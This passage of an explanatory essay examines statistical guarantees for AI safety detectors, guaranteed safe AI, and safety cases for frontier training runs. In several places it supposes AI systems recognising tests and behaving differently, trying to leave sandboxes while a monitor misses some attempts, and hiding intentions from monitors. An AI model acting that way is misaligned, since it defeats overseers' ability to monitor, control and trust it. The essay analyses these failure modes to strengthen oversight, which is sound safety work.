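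### Why two detectors may be little better than one

Adding a second detector, such as a radar, can reduce the error. If each detector misses an obstacle in 5% of rooms and the misses are independent, both miss in 0.25% of rooms. Dalrymple and colleagues call this calculation a standard tool of safety engineering and suggest using it for different sensors in a car or for several models that screen for malicious inputs. They state that the failures must be independent.

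Conformal prediction doesn't provide that condition. If each detector's failure rate is bounded at 5%, the rate at which both fail together can be anywhere from 0 to 5%. Suppose 4% of rooms contain a glass table that both detectors always miss, and in the remaining rooms each fails independently about 1% of the time. Each detector then fails in 5% of rooms, as before, but both fail together in about 4%, which is 16 times the 0.25% given by multiplying their failure rates.

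The team can instead treat the pair as one detector and calibrate it on rooms where both have run. Certifying a joint rate of 0.25% at 95% confidence would take at least 1,197 rooms, whereas a 5% bound on a single detector takes at least 59. The independence assumption therefore replaces more than a thousand observations. It is most doubtful for two probes on the same language model, or two classifiers with the same training data, because an unusual input is likely to cause errors in both.

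### World models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues would like to replace much of this testing with proof. They propose a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

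PwC is a modest example of this structure. Its world model consists of a static room and equations for the robot's motion, its specification is "no collisions", and its guarantee combines a proof about the planner with a statistical bound. More ambitious versions need specifications about people, injuries or deception, and nobody knows how to define these in terms of camera pixels or latent variables.

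A concept detector could fill this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete account of what humans want). At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks connect some of its terms to physical states. Suppose the formula says that the robot must never come within half a metre of a person. The verifier explores the futures that the world model predicts, each a list of latent variables. To apply the formula to these variables, it needs one detector to determine whether a person is present and another to estimate the distance.

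This connection limits the strength of the guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that the predicted chance of a violation is at most 0.01% per room. The proof doesn't cover real violations that occur because the world model predicts the wrong future or the detector misclassifies a correct prediction. If each of these errors happens in at most 5% of rooms, the chance of a real violation is at most 0.01% + 5% + 5% = 10.01% per room. Almost all of this bound comes from the two statistical premises, so a better proof would hardly lower it. The detector's 5% must also come from calibration on imagined states, as the section on world models explained.

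A planner that searches for good plans increases the risk from missed detections. Suppose it compares 1,000 routes, 200 of which pass too close to a person, and the detector misses 5% of these, so ten dangerous routes pass the check. If routes past people tend to be shorter, the planner may well choose one of the ten, and a 5% miss rate can make a violation nearly certain. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about the same effect in discussing Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. PwC's worst-case score partly addresses this because it requires the detector to be right about every state the planner could choose, but it was feasible only because 2,000 states were enough to cover a small room.

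Errors also accumulate over time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. It requires the error probability at each step to be at most ε whatever happened earlier. If the ε bound holds only on average, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, or zero in this example.

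### The case for quantitative bounds and the critics' reply

Proponents argue that ordinary testing can't justify high confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently, in which case no amount of testing would reveal the problem. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

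With a number, a regulator can also set a limit and check whether a developer meets it. But to show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles, the car must drive about three million miles without a failure, and even then the claim holds only for the same roads and traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. However, a car with exactly that rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time.

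Critics usually object to the idea that a proof could remove the need for empirical premises, not to the use of numbers. A proof is about symbols, and somebody has to establish that the symbols describe the machine and its surroundings. This is difficult but possible for a robot in a room, whereas the models needed for the threats that worry people most don't exist. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that predicting the effects of new biological molecules with such models would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of much human RNA is unknown. The speaker supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

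Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier can take into account. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model accurately. This second reply seems weak. To cause harm deliberately, an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the system might choose. It may also be much easier to build a network that predicts well than a model that people can inspect and verify.

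Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and making assumptions explicit is also the purpose of a safety case. But with this reply they concede the critics' main point about detectors. If "person" in the specification means whatever a neural network recognises as a person, the theorem contains an empirical premise, and the evidence for that premise will be a calibration set with all the limits described above.

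*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) moves in the same direction. It proposes learned world models that a verifier can analyse, with a measurable error between the detailed model and its symbolic summary. This error is again a statistical quantity, valid for the situations in which it was measured. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can all lead to unsafe decisions. Yu calls for measurements that connect the model's behaviour to the safety of the whole system in operation. PwC is one of the few examples in which researchers measured both.

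### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

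Concept detectors are already part of the evidence. OpenAI monitors its models with classifiers that read the activations at every token a model produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

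A Chinese news report on the guidelines (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*) gives more detail on some of the requirements. Monitoring must have high recall for known types of misbehaviour. A second team member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new finding might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect.

A bound on the miss rate would give "high recall" a definite meaning, but the assumptions from the robot example are harder to defend here. "Known types" limits the concept to misbehaviour already seen and labelled. The calibration unit has to be a whole attempt at a task, as for the agents in an earlier section. The model changes throughout the training run, so a threshold set at the beginning can drift in the way that Shire and Kim measured, and the team would have to recalibrate at intervals on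 attempts by the current model. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. Such an adjustment would break exchangeability between calibration and real use.

Training can also cause a closed-loop shift. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox 1,000 times during a training run, and the monitor misses 5% of those attempts, or 50. If flagged attempts earn no reward but some of the missed ones do, training reinforces the kinds of attempt the monitor misses, and the miss rate rises above the 5% measured at the start. PwC calibrates over every state, which isn't possible for a language model because nobody can list the states it might reach.

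OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company combines sandboxes, monitoring, alignment training and other protections so that when one fails, the others can prevent or limit harm. Layering protections is sensible, but multiplying their failure rates in a safety case requires evidence that they fail independently. A model capable enough to find a flaw in its sandbox may also be better at hiding its intentions from a monitor. Tests in which a model tries to defeat all the layers together would provide more relevant evidence than separate tests of each one.
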